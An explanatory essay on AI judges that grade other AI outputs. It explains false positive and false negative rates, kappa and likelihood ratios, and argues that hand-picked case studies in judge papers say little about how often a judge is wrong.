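# Hand-picked cases as evidence about AI judges

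## What is an AI judge, and what is a case study of one?

An AI judge is an AI system that grades or compares the outputs of other AI systems. In most current work the judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of model that runs a chatbot, and researchers call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". A developer puts a task and an answer into a prompt, the model writes a reply, and a short program extracts the verdict from it. Older automatic measures mostly counted the words an output shares with a reference text. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey of the field, *From Generation to Judgment*, that this works badly for open-ended tasks, and paying people to grade thousands of answers is expensive.

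Papers that argue for a new judge often rely partly on a few cases in which it was right and an older judge was wrong. These examples may be accurate without being evidence of how often the new judge errs. Discussing that question properly requires some vocabulary.

### What goes in and what comes out

Li and colleagues write the process as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the judge, the Cs are the candidate outputs and R is the result. With one candidate the judgment is "pointwise", with two it is "pairwise", and with more it is "listwise". The result can be a score, a ranking or a selection. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, use a fuller formula from another survey. That formula's inputs also include the marking criteria and, optionally, a reference answer, and its outputs also include an explanation of the verdict and feedback on how to improve the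 answer.

One judge prompt template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks for a step-by-step analysis and then a whole number from 1 to 10, and another presents two responses and asks which is better. The judge prompt in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) asks for brief reasoning followed by "Yes" or "No" on whether the agent succeeded, and instructs the judge to ignore the response's length. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), the developers run the judge once for each item of a rubric (a list of criteria), and each time it writes a critique before answering true or false. Some items describe faults, so readers need the rubric to interpret even a one-word verdict. For example, if the item is "Is overly verbose" and the response is concise, the correct verdict is "false", which counts in the response's favor.

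All of these settings are part of the judge. *Dear Algo* (2026), a paper on search and recommendation, treats a judge as the combination of model version, prompt, rubric, scale, decoding (the settings by which the model picks its words) and threshold, and says that any validation applies to the whole combination. Two papers that both use "GPT-5.2 as the judge" may therefore be using quite different judges.

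A verifier is a judge with the narrower job of deciding whether an output is correct or whether an agent completed a task. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) defines one as a function that takes a goal and a trajectory and returns a score. The goal might be booking the cheapest flight from Seattle to Boston on a given date. The trajectory records everything the agent clicked and typed, with a screenshot at each step. In the simplest version the score is 1 for success and 0 for failure, though the paper's own system, the Universal Verifier, also grades how well the agent worked and diagnoses what went wrong. Some writers use the word more widely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, also counts sets of unit tests and programs that compare a final answer with an answer key as verifiers. These involve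 no model, so they are not judges in the sense used above.

### Where judges are used

The most familiar use of AI judges is scoring benchmarks. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, the judge receives the exam task, a reference solution and the candidate's solution, and awards up to 100 points across several dimensions. A table converts the total to the 0–18 scale of German law exams, where 4 or more is a pass. The leaderboard's pass rates therefore reduce each long written assessment to a pass or a fail.

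Judges also choose among several answers that a system generates, and they supply rewards in training. In the scheme that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model writes a group of responses to one prompt, the verifier gives each a 1 or a 0, and training makes the responses that beat the group's average more likely. This training amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including mistakes.

The last common use is monitoring. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers and students, runs judges over its live product to flag outputs that fail on student safety, tone, teaching value or structure. The purpose of each flag is to prompt a human analyst to investigate.

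### The four outcomes of a verdict

In all of these uses a judge produces thousands of verdicts, so its quality is measured by rates over a population of outputs. Rosset and colleagues, for example, define verifier quality as agreement with human labels over a set of labelled trajectories. The reference label is the answer treated as correct when someone marks a verdict. It usually comes from people, who sometimes disagree.

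If a judge either accepts or rejects each output, and acceptance counts as "positive", every verdict has one of four outcomes. Accepting a good output is a true positive, accepting a bad one is a false positive, rejecting a bad one is a true negative, and rejecting a good one is a false negative.

Suppose 80 of 100 outputs are good and 20 are bad. The judge accepts 76 of the good ones and 12 of the bad ones.

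| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good output | 76 (true positives) | 4 (false negatives) | 80 |
| Bad output | 12 (false positives) | 8 (true negatives) | 20 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, 76 plus 8 out of 100, or 84%. The false positive rate is the share of bad outputs that the judge accepts, 12 out of 20, or 60%. The false negative rate is the share of good outputs that it rejects, 4 out of 80, or 5%.

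So a judge with 84% accuracy accepts most of the bad outputs it grades. Its accuracy looks high because 80% of the outputs are good and the judge is lenient. A judge that accepted every output would be 80% accurate, with a false positive rate of 100%.

This pattern occurs in real tests. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for safety judges, tested Llama Guard 4, Meta's safety classifier, on about 35,000 responses. The classifier was 82% accurate, but it caught only 43% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 8% of the safe ones. Those figures imply that about a fifth of the responses were unsafe, so a judge that passed every response would also have scored roughly 80%.

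Accuracy can also stay nearly the same when a judge starts making different kinds of errors. Rosset and colleagues took the judge that comes with WebVoyager, a benchmark of web tasks, and replaced its model, GPT-4o, with the newer GPT-5.2. On 140 trajectories labelled by their own experts, accuracy rose only from 67% to 70%. But the judge went from lenient to harsh, as its false positive rate fell from 45% to 10% and its false negative rate rose from 24% to 44%.

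The literature has no fixed meaning for "positive". Safety work tries to detect bad outputs, so "positive" often means "unsafe", and for Rohlfs and colleagues a false positive is a flag on an output that was fine. If acceptance is the positive verdict, the same mistake is a false negative. It helps to check which meaning each paper uses before comparing their numbers.

### Agreement beyond chance

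Cohen's kappa is meant to correct accuracy for agreement that happens by chance. The psychologist and statistician Jacob Cohen proposed it in 1960 for pairs of human raters. As McHugh explains in *Interrater reliability* (2012), the worry was that raters who don't know the answer will guess, and that some of their guesses will match. Kappa is (p − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where p is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each verdict.

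In the example, 80% of outputs are labelled good and the judge accepts 88%. If the labels and the judge's verdicts were independent, both would be favourable 0.80 × 0.88 = 70.4% of the time and both unfavourable 0.20 × 0.12 = 2.4% of the time, so they would agree 72.8% of the time by chance. The observed agreement is 84%, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.728) / (1 − 0.728), or about 0.41, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

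The accept-everything judge gets a kappa of exactly 0. The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a teaching page on kappa, describes the reverse case, in which one observer answers "No" 80 times out of 100 and another answers "No" every time. They agree on 80% of cases, but their kappa is 0.

A score of 0.41 is at the bottom of the "moderate" range, 0.41 to 0.60, on a widely used scale that the York page adapts from Landis and Koch. McHugh thinks that label is far too generous for health research and treats anything below 0.60 as inadequate. According to the York page, whether a score is good enough depends on what the assessment is for, which seems right.

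Kappa's second weakness is that it changes with the base rate, the share of judged outputs that are bad (or good). If the same judge, with error rates of 60% on bad outputs and 5% on good ones, gets 20 good outputs and 80 bad ones, it accepts 19 of the good and 48 of the bad. Accuracy drops from 84% to 51% and kappa from 0.41 to about 0.19. The base rate also affects how likely a single verdict is to be correct. At MagicSchool, only 0.6% of flags were correct before Rohlfs and colleagues reworked the system.

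Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, also object to kappa on these grounds. They add that kappa measures whether two raters are consistent with each other, and that a correction for chance is irrelevant if the reference labels are the truth. They prefer Youden's J, which is 1 minus the false positive rate minus the false negative rate. For the 100 outputs, J is 1 − 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.35. With that J, if one model really produces good outputs 10 percentage points more often than another, and the judge errs at the same rates on both, the judge will report a gap of 3.5 points on average. In Gupta and Joshi's work on training, J is also the factor by which a verifier's random errors shrink the reward signal.

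Their objection is strong when the labels are reliable, but when the labels are themselves markers' opinions, kappa at least treats the comparison as one between two opinions. The two error rates and the base rate are enough to calculate every other figure above, but no single summary figure is enough to recover those three. According to *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the established benchmarks for judges still use raw agreement as their headline measure.

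Consistency is a separate property. Chehbouni and colleagues explain that in measurement theory, "reliability" concerns random error, meaning results that change when someone repeats the same procedure, and "validity" concerns systematic error. The judge that accepts everything is perfectly reliable in this sense. But when people ask in everyday speech how reliable a judge is, they usually want to know how often it is wrong, and in which direction.

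### The case study

A case is one input, the output that the judge assessed, and the judge's verdict, all shown in full to a reader. A case study of a judge uses one or a few cases to make a point about the judge. A case is hand-picked if whoever chose it had already seen the verdict.

A case study usually shows two judges' verdicts on the same trajectory side by side. Suppose a user asks an agent to order a jacket in medium, and the agent reports success, but a screenshot halfway through shows a large in the basket. Judge A rejects the trajectory and cites the screenshot. Judge B accepts it and repeats the agent's own summary. The paper prints both verdicts, perhaps with the key sentence in colour, and the reader can see that A is right. Rosset and colleagues report error rates in their main text and include an appendix that compares an older verifier with their improved one on three examples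 in this way.

In the table, that case adds one true negative to A's count and one false positive to B's. It is a discordant case, meaning that one judge is right and the other wrong. It doesn't show how many bad outputs each judge saw or how either judge treats good ones. The judge in the 100-output example accepts 60% of bad work, but it also correctly rejected 8 bad outputs, which is enough to fill an appendix of case studies.

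A comparison by Collot and colleagues shows the difficulty more clearly. Two judges marked the same 1,000 responses, 83 of which broke a safety rule. The first judge missed 20 of the violations and wrongly flagged 133 acceptable responses. The second missed 36 and wrongly flagged 69. So the first judge caught at least 16 violations that the second missed, and the second passed at least 64 acceptable responses that the first wrongly flagged. A supporter of either judge could fill a page with real cases in which that judge was right and the other was wrong. Which judge is better overall also depends on the measure. The second is more accurate, at 90% to 85%, but Collot and colleagues favour the first because it separates violations from acceptable responses better.

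If a paper presents three such cases, its reader sees only those three, not the 16 or the 64. What can the reader infer from them about the judges' false positive rates, false negative rates, accuracy and kappa?

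## How are the published cases chosen?

Someone ran both judges on a pool of outputs, looked through the results, and picked three cases to publish, leaving out the rest. Papers rarely describe this process, but its stages are easy to reconstruct by following one case, such as the jacket order, from the pool to the published paper.

### From the pool to the page

Before researchers can find the jacket case, they have to decide whether to search a public benchmark, their own test set or the logs of a live product. A judge can do well on one and badly on another. In *VRPRM*, Chen, Yue and colleagues (2025) built a judge that scores each step of a solution to a problem with a picture. They used it to pick the best of eight answers on six benchmarks, with three sizes of the model that wrote the answers. For every size, the largest gain came on LogicVista, a set of visual logic puzzles, where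 accuracy rose by 34 to 38 percentage points. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions, it rose by 7 to 18 points. Their only worked example is a LogicVista puzzle. They may have picked it because a puzzle is easy to print, but it shows the judge on the benchmark where it helped most.

Authors also choose which run to show. A judge can give different verdicts on the same trajectory in two runs, and developers try many versions before they publish. *Grounding the Score* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compares 27 configurations of a verifier for visual mathematics. With the judge's temperature (which controls how randomly a model picks its words) at 0.5, the overall score for step verdicts was 66.0, against 67.5 for the main version, so the two versions gave different verdicts on at least some steps. If judge A rejects the jacket order in two runs out of three, an author who prints one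 run can show either result.

The next filter removes most of the pool. Suppose the pool holds 1,000 trajectories and the two judges disagree on 120 of them, with A right on 70 and B right on 50. The 880 on which they agree would not interest most readers, even though both judges may be wrong on some of them. The 50 that B got right don't support a paper's argument for A. That leaves 70 candidates, including the jacket order.

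Wang and colleagues must have had some cases like those 50. They also offer their method as an add-on for general-purpose models, and it raised the overall score of all six models they tried. But it lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by 2.1 points on one of the benchmark's five parts, and a Qwen model's score by 2.3 points on another. A score can't fall unless some verdicts change from right to wrong, and none of the paper's case studies shows such a verdict.

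Of the 70 remaining candidates, authors will prefer those that a reader can grasp in half a minute. The jacket order is ideal, because one screenshot contradicts the agent's summary. Proving that an agent failed to confirm a booking somewhere in a run of 60 screenshots would take several pages. Even a suitable case may need trimming. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simplified the model's outputs "for clarity" in the only case study in *PRM-BAS*, though they write that they kept the original intent. Preferring cases that are quick to grasp is reasonable, but it favours errors that are easy to see, which may also be the ones a judge catches most easily.

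Some cases come from the judge's development. Developers improve a judge by reading its mistakes. If the jacket order was one of those mistakes and led them to add a line about checking the basket to the prompt, the new judge's success on it is unsurprising. A milder form of reuse is to take the printed cases from a benchmark already used to compare versions of the judge. Wang and colleagues kept VisualProcessBench, a benchmark of solutions with a label on every step, out of their training data, but they compared their 27 configurations on it and took their three case studies from it.

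The last selection happens when someone quotes the case. In their main text, Chen and colleagues cite the LogicVista puzzle as showing how their judge works out a visual rule, finds the first error and rejects the conclusions that depend on it. This wording describes how the judge generally behaves, based on one puzzle. Anyone who repeats the sentence in a talk or a later paper will probably leave out the appendix and the fact that there was only one example.

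Critics of an AI judge also hand-pick cases. They look for wrong verdicts, prefer those that are embarrassing and easy to explain, and leave out the thousands that were right. Often the critic is also an advocate for another judge. Wang and colleagues, for example, open their paper with an error by a rival judge, VisualPRM, which rewarded a step that relied on a "cylindrical hole" missing from the picture.

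When Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) collected training data for *Let's Verify Step by Step*, they deliberately searched for failures. They mostly showed their human labellers solutions that had reached a wrong answer but that their best verifier so far had scored highly, so they knew the verifier was mistaken about at least one step in each. In the main phase of the work, only 13% of the labelled solutions ended in the right answer. Choosing solutions this way is good for finding a verifier's weaknesses, but an error rate computed on them would greatly exaggerate how often the verifier errs on ordinary solutions.

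Researchers can hand-pick cases in good faith. A case drawn at random would usually show two judges agreeing about something obvious, which would teach the reader little about how either works. Researchers who want to explain a mechanism therefore have good reason to choose a clear example. The problem arises when readers, or the researchers themselves, treat that example as a measurement.

### Two early displays

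Two papers from OpenAI, both from before the current wave of judge papers, were open about their selection.

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained verifiers, models that predict whether a solution to a grade-school math problem is correct. A verifier updates its prediction after every token, which is a word or piece of a word. An appendix shows "Five cherry-picked samples" with the text shaded green where the verifier's score is high and red where it is low.

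The five cases are one true positive, one true negative, one false positive and two false negatives. In the true negative, the solution gives total spending as $64 when it should be $88, and the shading turns red after the mistake. In the false positive, the solution subtracts $400 from the price of the wrong piece of jewellery, and the verifier misses the error. The authors suggest that an ambiguous phrase in the problem may explain one of the false negatives. In the other, the solution reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, and the authors agree with the verifier.

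The verifier's 40% accuracy on these five cases, worse than a coin toss, can't be a fair estimate of its overall accuracy. On the full dataset, using a verifier to choose among 100 solutions per problem helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. The authors evidently chose the cases to show different kinds of behaviour, including errors, which are instructive. They describe another set of examples in the same paper as "slightly cherry-picked for diversity", and that set includes a problem about buying school books that all four systems shown got wrong.

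They also write that verifiers "occasionally" mix up which quantity belongs to which object, a claim about frequency that the display supports with one example.

Lightman and colleagues built on this work with a verifier that scores each step of solutions to harder, competition-style problems. They trained it on about 800,000 human labels for individual steps. Their appendix prints four true positives, four true negatives and four false positives. They call the true positives cherry-picked and don't explain how they chose the other eight.

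The false positives show some of the kinds of error that get past the verifier. One solution undercounts the ways to exchange coloured balls by a factor of two, and another gives a sequence a period of 12 terms when the true period is 10. All eight wrong solutions in the display have a mistake at an identifiable numbered step, which fits the preference for errors that are easy to explain.

The twelve printed cases don't show the verifier's real error rate. The verifier accepted four of the eight wrong solutions, but this 50% false positive rate comes entirely from the decision to print four accepted and four rejected wrong solutions. If only two false positives had been printed, the same count would give two out of six, or 33%. The display also contains no false negatives, but the verifier may still have rejected good solutions that weren't printed.

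The true positives went through two rounds of selection. The model wrote 1,860 solutions to each problem, and the paper prints the one that the verifier ranked first. The authors then picked four problems where that solution was correct. On the hardest of these, only 0.1% of the model's solutions were correct, or about two of the 1,860, and the verifier ranked a correct one first. That result is impressive, but it covers one problem, and the printed cases don't show how often the verifier failed on problems of similar difficulty.

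A figure in the main text shows a right and a wrong solution to the same problem, and the verifier grades both correctly. The four false positives are on the last pages of the appendix, where fewer readers will find them.

### Why 78.2% isn't the verifier's accuracy

Lightman and colleagues report that the verifier solved 78.2% of 500 test problems, which they had drawn uniformly at random from a larger test set. The published cases have no such clear selection rule.

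But the 78.2% measures how well the verifier selects answers. For each problem, the verifier ranks 1,860 solutions, and a program checks whether the top one has the right final answer. It did for 391 problems and didn't for 109. Each problem therefore gives one result, and the other 1,859 scores matter only in being lower than the top score.

A verifier can therefore do well on this test while many of its individual verdicts are wrong. On one of the twelve printed problems, 93.5% of the model's solutions were correct, so a verifier that ranked them at random would put a correct one first just as often. Taking the most common final answer, with no verifier, solved 69.6% of the 500 problems. An older kind of verifier, trained only on whether the final answer was right, reached 72.4%.

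The reverse can also happen. Suppose a verifier correctly judged 99% of the wrong solutions to the problem with about two correct ones, but gave the remaining 1% very high scores. It would be right almost every time, but any of about 18 wrong solutions could rank first instead of a correct one. If no solution to a problem is correct, even a perfect verifier can't select a correct one.

Ranking also doesn't depend on the absolute level of the scores. If someone halved every score, the order and the 78.2% would stay the same. But a judge that accepts solutions above a fixed threshold would reject many it used to accept, so its false positive and false negative rates would change. The 78.2% is good evidence that the verifier helps to choose among many solutions, which is what the experiment was designed to test, but it doesn't measure the false positive rate.

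### Case studies in four recent papers

Hu, Chen, Wang and their colleagues all include case studies of a judge that scores steps in visual reasoning. *SketchVL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does too, with a judge that grades the marks a model draws on a chart while working out an answer.

These four papers came from an editor's suggestions, not a systematic search, and they all cover one narrow kind of judge. They show that the practice exists and what it looks like, but not how common it is. The table lists them alongside the two older displays.

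| Paper | Cases in the display | Errors by the authors' judge | Selection rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues | 5 | 3, going by the final answer | None, but labelled "cherry-picked" |
| Lightman and colleagues | 12 | 4 | None, but four labelled "cherry-picked" |
| Hu and colleagues | 1 | 0 | None |
| Chen and colleagues | 1, with two solutions | 0 | None |
| Huang and colleagues | 1, plus a heatmap | 0 | None, but labelled "successful" |
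| Wang and colleagues | 3 | 0 | None |

The three cases from Wang and colleagues contain 17 steps, and the verifier's verdict matches the human label on all 17. On the whole benchmark, its macro-F1 is 67.5 out of 100. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for correct steps and the F1 for incorrect steps. The F1 for incorrect steps combines the share of steps the verifier called incorrect that really were incorrect and the share of all incorrect steps that it found. The F1 for correct steps is calculated the same way. A verifier with a score of 67.5 makes many mistakes, so three cases with no mistakes make it look more accurate than it is. Wang and colleagues print the overall score prominently, and a reader who looks at both can correct the impression.

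The same is true of Chen and colleagues, whose judge has a macro-F1 of 69.2. In their example, every step of the correct solution scores 1.0. The incorrect solution's score drops almost to zero at the third step, which miscounts the shaded petals in a picture, and stays low afterwards.

The same authors were careful in choosing which version of the judge to report, but they don't explain how they picked the puzzle. Training produced several saved versions, and the one from step 150 did slightly better on validation data than the final one from step 600. They used the final version for all their results and explained that they hadn't picked a version by its validation score.

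The case study in the paper by Hu and colleagues fits poorly with the reasoning behind their method. Their system builds a solution piece by piece and uses the judge to decide which partial solutions to keep. Hu and colleagues found that the judge struggles to assess early steps, when it has little context, so the system keeps more partial solutions at the start. But in their printed example, a geometry problem, the judge correctly marks down bad candidates at the first two steps. They present the other rejections as correct too. An example of a wrong early rejection would have illustrated their argument better.

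Huang and colleagues rely on their case more heavily than the others do. They had no standard benchmark for their judge, which they list as a limitation, so they assessed its scoring "intuitively through visualization". One half of the figure shows a successful case with a score for each drawing step. For the other half, they fixed a single instruction, placed the mark in each cell of an 8-by-8 grid over the image and coloured the cells by score. The highest scores fell in the right area. The heatmap is more systematic than a single verdict because it shows 64, but they all concern one instruction on one image.

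Their other evidence about the judge is indirect. They used its scores to train a small chart-reading model, then repeated the training with random scores. The two trained models came within two points of each other on all seven benchmarks, and the one trained with random scores did better on one of them. The authors conclude that the judge provides a meaningful signal. Most of the differences support this, but they are small, and the figure showing a successful case makes the judge look much more useful than these differences do.

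### Audits of neighbouring fields

Researchers in other parts of AI have counted how often papers rely on hand-picked examples or leave out failures. None of these audits covers papers on AI judges, but the habits they describe are similar.

*Underreporting of Errors in NLG Output, and What to Do About It* (van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues, 2021) looked at papers on systems that generate text. Of 71 eligible papers, 5 (7%) included an error analysis, an organised account of the mistakes a system makes. A paper without one may still report an accurate average score, but its readers don't learn what the failures look like, and any examples it prints are likely to be successes.

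A more direct parallel is *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, in which Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2023) reviewed more than 300 papers that introduced methods for explaining AI systems' decisions. One in three of those papers evaluated its method with anecdotal evidence alone, usually a few explanations that look sensible to the reader. Wang and Chen and their colleagues do better than that, because they publish overall scores for their judges. Huang and colleagues' direct evidence about their judge is close to anecdotal.

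Whole datasets can also be hand-picked. Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2019) describe a widely used collection of test data in *The UCR Time Series Archive*. To warn its users, they made a worthless idea look like an improvement by choosing which 20 of the archive's 128 datasets to report. This can be done without false numbers, and the result looks far more rigorous than three printed cases because a table of 20 datasets resembles a systematic test. A judge paper that reports results on a few benchmarks could be selective in the same way.

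### Can a reader detect the selection?

In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) tested whether a careful reader with access to the code could detect cherry-picking in a related setting. A counterfactual explanation tells someone what would have had to be different for a model to reach another decision. In their example, Bob's model turns down Alice for a loan. Bob tells her that a higher income and two more years of work would have been enough. He doesn't mention an equally true explanation, that the model would have accepted her if she were a man.

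Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if it isn't the best one under the provider's real ranking rule. Bob had said he preferred explanations that change as few things as possible. He broke his own rule by choosing the first explanation, which changes two things, over the second, which changes one.

They then ran a version of this on Adult, a standard dataset about people's incomes. A program generated ten candidate explanations for each person, and Bob avoided any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. Alice, now an auditor, had the code, the model and Bob's stated rule for ranking the candidates. When Bob claimed to rank them by their overall distance from the person's real data, Alice could catch him because some of his choices were visibly worse than the alternatives. When he claimed to rank them by the number of changed features, Alice found no violations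 among the first ten people and had to check 100 to find 8 for whom his choice broke the rule.

Detection became harder when the random seeds varied. A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, and a different seed can produce a different explanation for the same person. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, with one run in each pair restricted to non-sensitive features and the other unrestricted, and averaged each run over 500 people. In 25 of the pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted one, so ordinary variation between runs was large enough to hide the selection. Bob's censored explanations sometimes looked better than honest ones on the measure that an auditor might use to catch him.

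Bob can also choose his rule after he has seen the candidates. In a worked example with five explanations, the one that changes the fewest features involves gender. Under a common measure of distance, a different explanation that doesn't involve gender is slightly closer, at 1.025 against 1.044. If Bob announces the second rule, his choice follows it, and Alice can reproduce everything. Sharing code doesn't solve this, because the code needn't include the rules, settings and runs that Bob tried and dropped. Hinns and colleagues therefore trust fixing the procedure beforehand more than detecting abuse afterwards.

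Their experiments involve explanations of simple models, so the numbers don't carry over to AI judges. The difficulty still applies, because researchers who present a judge can also choose the benchmark, the run and the reason they give for showing a case. A reader can rerun the judge on the jacket order and get the same verdict. That confirms that the case is real, but the reader learns nothing about the 50 trajectories on which the older judge was right.

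## How much does a hand-picked case say about a judge's reliability?

How much we can learn about the judge's other verdicts from a case like the jacket order depends on how likely the reader would be to see it if the judge were good, compared with if the judge were poor.

### Likelihood ratios

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the case if the judge is good, divided by the probability of seeing it if the judge is poor. A ratio above 1 is evidence that the judge is good, and a ratio below 1 is evidence that it is poor. By Bayes' rule, a reader's new odds that the judge is good are the old odds multiplied by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

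Suppose a good judge is right 90% of the time and a poor one 60% of the time. Someone draws three outputs at random, and a judge that could be either one is right about all three. The good judge would do this with probability 0.9³, or 72.9%, and the poor one with probability 0.6³, or 21.6%, so the result is about 3.4 times as likely with the good judge. This is modest evidence, but checking three cases takes little work. A reader who started at even odds should now be 77% confident that the judge is the good one.

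Now suppose an author runs the judge on 100 outputs, reads all the verdicts, and prints three that were right. The good judge would get about 90 right and the poor one about 60, so the probability of finding three successes to print is practically 1 for either judge, and so is the ratio of the two probabilities. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls a signal "neutral" if it is equally probable whatever the truth is. Three successes picked from 100 verdicts are very close to neutral.

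An author needs only three correct outputs. The table gives the probability that each judge gets at least three right, which depends mainly on the size of the pool.

| Size of pool | Judge that is right 90% of the time | Judge that is right 60% of the time | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72.9% | 21.6% | 3.4 |
| 4 | 94.8% | 47.5% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 99.1% | 68.3% | 1.45 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 98.8% | 1.01 |
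| 100 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 1.00 |

Every row has the same three printed successes, but their value as evidence depends on how many cases they were picked from. With a pool of five, the poor judge produces fewer than three successes about a third of the time, so printing three is still some evidence that a judge is reliable. With a pool of ten, it is almost no evidence.

A judge that is right only 5% of the time would usually pass this test too, because it would get at least three outputs right out of 100 in 88% of attempts. The 90% judge is therefore only 1.13 times as likely to pass.

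Printing more cases would help if they made up a large share of the pool. The 60% judge gets 75 or more outputs right out of 100 only about once in 840 attempts, while the 90% judge almost always does. Printing 75 successes from a known pool of 100 would therefore be very strong evidence for the 90% judge. But nobody prints 75 full trajectories, and reporting the count would be easier.

### A worse judge with 40 winning cases

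Papers usually print cases to show that one judge beats another. Suppose two judges mark the same 500 labelled outputs.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| A wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 420 | 80 | 500 |

B is the better judge, with 84% accuracy against A's 80%. But A was right and B was wrong on 40 outputs, enough for someone arguing for A to write thirteen papers with three cases each and never repeat a case.

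In a second table with the two judges swapped, A would have 84% and B 80%, and A's advocate would have 60 winning cases to choose from. The advocate could find three such cases in either table, so a reader who sees three can't tell which table they came from, and the likelihood ratio is again 1.

If someone had drawn the three cases at random from the 100 discordant ones, they would be worth more. All three would go to A about 6% of the time under the original table and 21% of the time under the swapped one, which gives a ratio of about 3.5 in A's favour. (Whether a split of 60 to 40 could itself be luck is a matter for a significance test, which belongs with the question of sample size.)

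Three printed cases in which A was right and B was wrong prove only that this happened at least three times. A could have been right on just those 3 outputs out of 500, and B on the other 497. No sensible reader would believe that, but this is because of what they already know about language models, not because of the three cases.

Wins over a rival are rarer than plain successes, so the pool must be larger before the ratio falls to about 1. In the two tables, A alone is right on 8% or 12% of outputs. If an author has only 20 outputs to choose from, finding three such wins is more likely under the table where A is better, by a ratio of about 2.1. With 100 outputs, the ratio falls to 1.01.

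### Where the argument could fail

The argument assumes that the author knew the verdicts before choosing, that the pool was large, that the reader doesn't know the selection rule, and that the reader wants to learn a rate. Each assumption can be disputed.

Authors sometimes choose an example before they run the judge, perhaps because they use the same task as an illustration throughout the paper. Three successes chosen that way would keep their full ratio of 3.4, but a reader usually can't tell whether the choice was blind. If the reader thinks it equally likely that the author chose blind or chose from a large pool of successes, the ratio drops to 1.42. It drops this far because a blind choice would often have turned up a failure, especially with a poor judge, so three successes suggest selection. If the reader gives a blind choice only a 20% chance, the ratio is 1.12.

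Expert labels on long agent trajectories are expensive, but Rosset and colleagues had 140 of them for one of their comparisons, and a pool that size is more than enough to bring the ratio to 1. A pool of fewer than ten outputs would be unusual. The author also has more options than the number of outputs suggests, because each additional run or version of the prompt offers another chance of a verdict worth printing.

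Komiyama and Maehara (2018), in *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, calculated how quickly the chance of a false alarm grows when researchers choose which datasets to report. They consider a new algorithm that is no better than the old one, and a statistical test that has a 5% chance of wrongly finding an improvement on any one dataset. With N datasets, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − 0.05)ᴺ, which is 64% for 20 datasets.

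Requiring results on many datasets doesn't fix this. Komiyama and Maehara prove that an author who can leave out somewhat more than half of a large collection can still claim a false improvement. Suppose there are 100 datasets and no true improvement, and the measured differences follow a normal distribution around zero. The best 50 will average about 0.8 standard deviations above zero. The usual test treats those 50 as a random sample, so an average of only 0.23 would count as a significant improvement. On 66 real classification datasets, one method beat another on most, but Komiyama and Maehara could select a subset that showed the opposite. They also describe a test that corrects for the selection, but it requires knowing how many datasets the author chose from, which they call "generally hard to infer".

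Publishing the selection rule makes the cases informative only to the extent that the rule could have exposed a poor judge's errors. The ratio stays at 1 if a paper openly says, "We show three outputs that our judge marked correctly." If the rule is instead "We show the first three outputs in the test file," the 60% judge would have made at least one error on those outputs 78% of the time, and the author would have had to print it.

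The objection about rates is right. A hand-picked case has a likelihood ratio of 1 for how often a judge is correct, so it gives no evidence about that. It may still help a reader understand how the judge reaches its verdicts. It can also show that the judge is able to catch a certain kind of error, because a single example is enough to show that, however it was chosen.

### Can readers allow for the selection?

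Another objection, from economics, is that everyone knows advocates show their best evidence, so a sensible reader will discount it and treat any omission as a clue.

In the classic version, from Milgrom's paper, a salesman has N pieces of data about a product. He can hide any of them but can't lie about them, and the buyer can tell when he is hiding something. The buyer also knows that the salesman wants to sell as much as possible. Milgrom proves that in equilibrium, where each side responds as well as it can to the other, the salesman discloses everything relevant.

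Suppose every developer knows how accurate their own judge is and can choose whether to publish that figure. If readers assumed that any judge without a published figure was average, developers with above-average judges would publish. The remaining judges would then be worse than average, and readers would lower their opinion of them, so the developers with the best of those would publish too. This would continue until only the developers with the worst judges had nothing to gain by publishing. On this account, when a paper prints three good cases and no error rates, readers can take the missing error rates as evidence that the judge is poor.

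This works only if readers are sure that the author has the missing number. Milgrom notes that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes what happens when the buyer can't verify it. A seller's test of a product is occasionally inconclusive, so a seller with a bad result can keep quiet and the buyer can't distinguish him from a seller with no result. The bad product then passes for a slightly better one. Huang and colleagues, for example, had no standard benchmark for their judge, so their readers can't treat the missing score as a hidden bad score.

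People also seem to be poor at noticing missing information. In a laboratory experiment, *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* found that senders with two attributes to report disclosed more unfavourable information than senders with one, because they expected receivers to be suspicious of any attribute they left out. But the receivers didn't become more suspicious. If readers of papers about AI judges are similar, a page of bad outputs that the judge correctly rejected won't make them wonder how it treats good ones.

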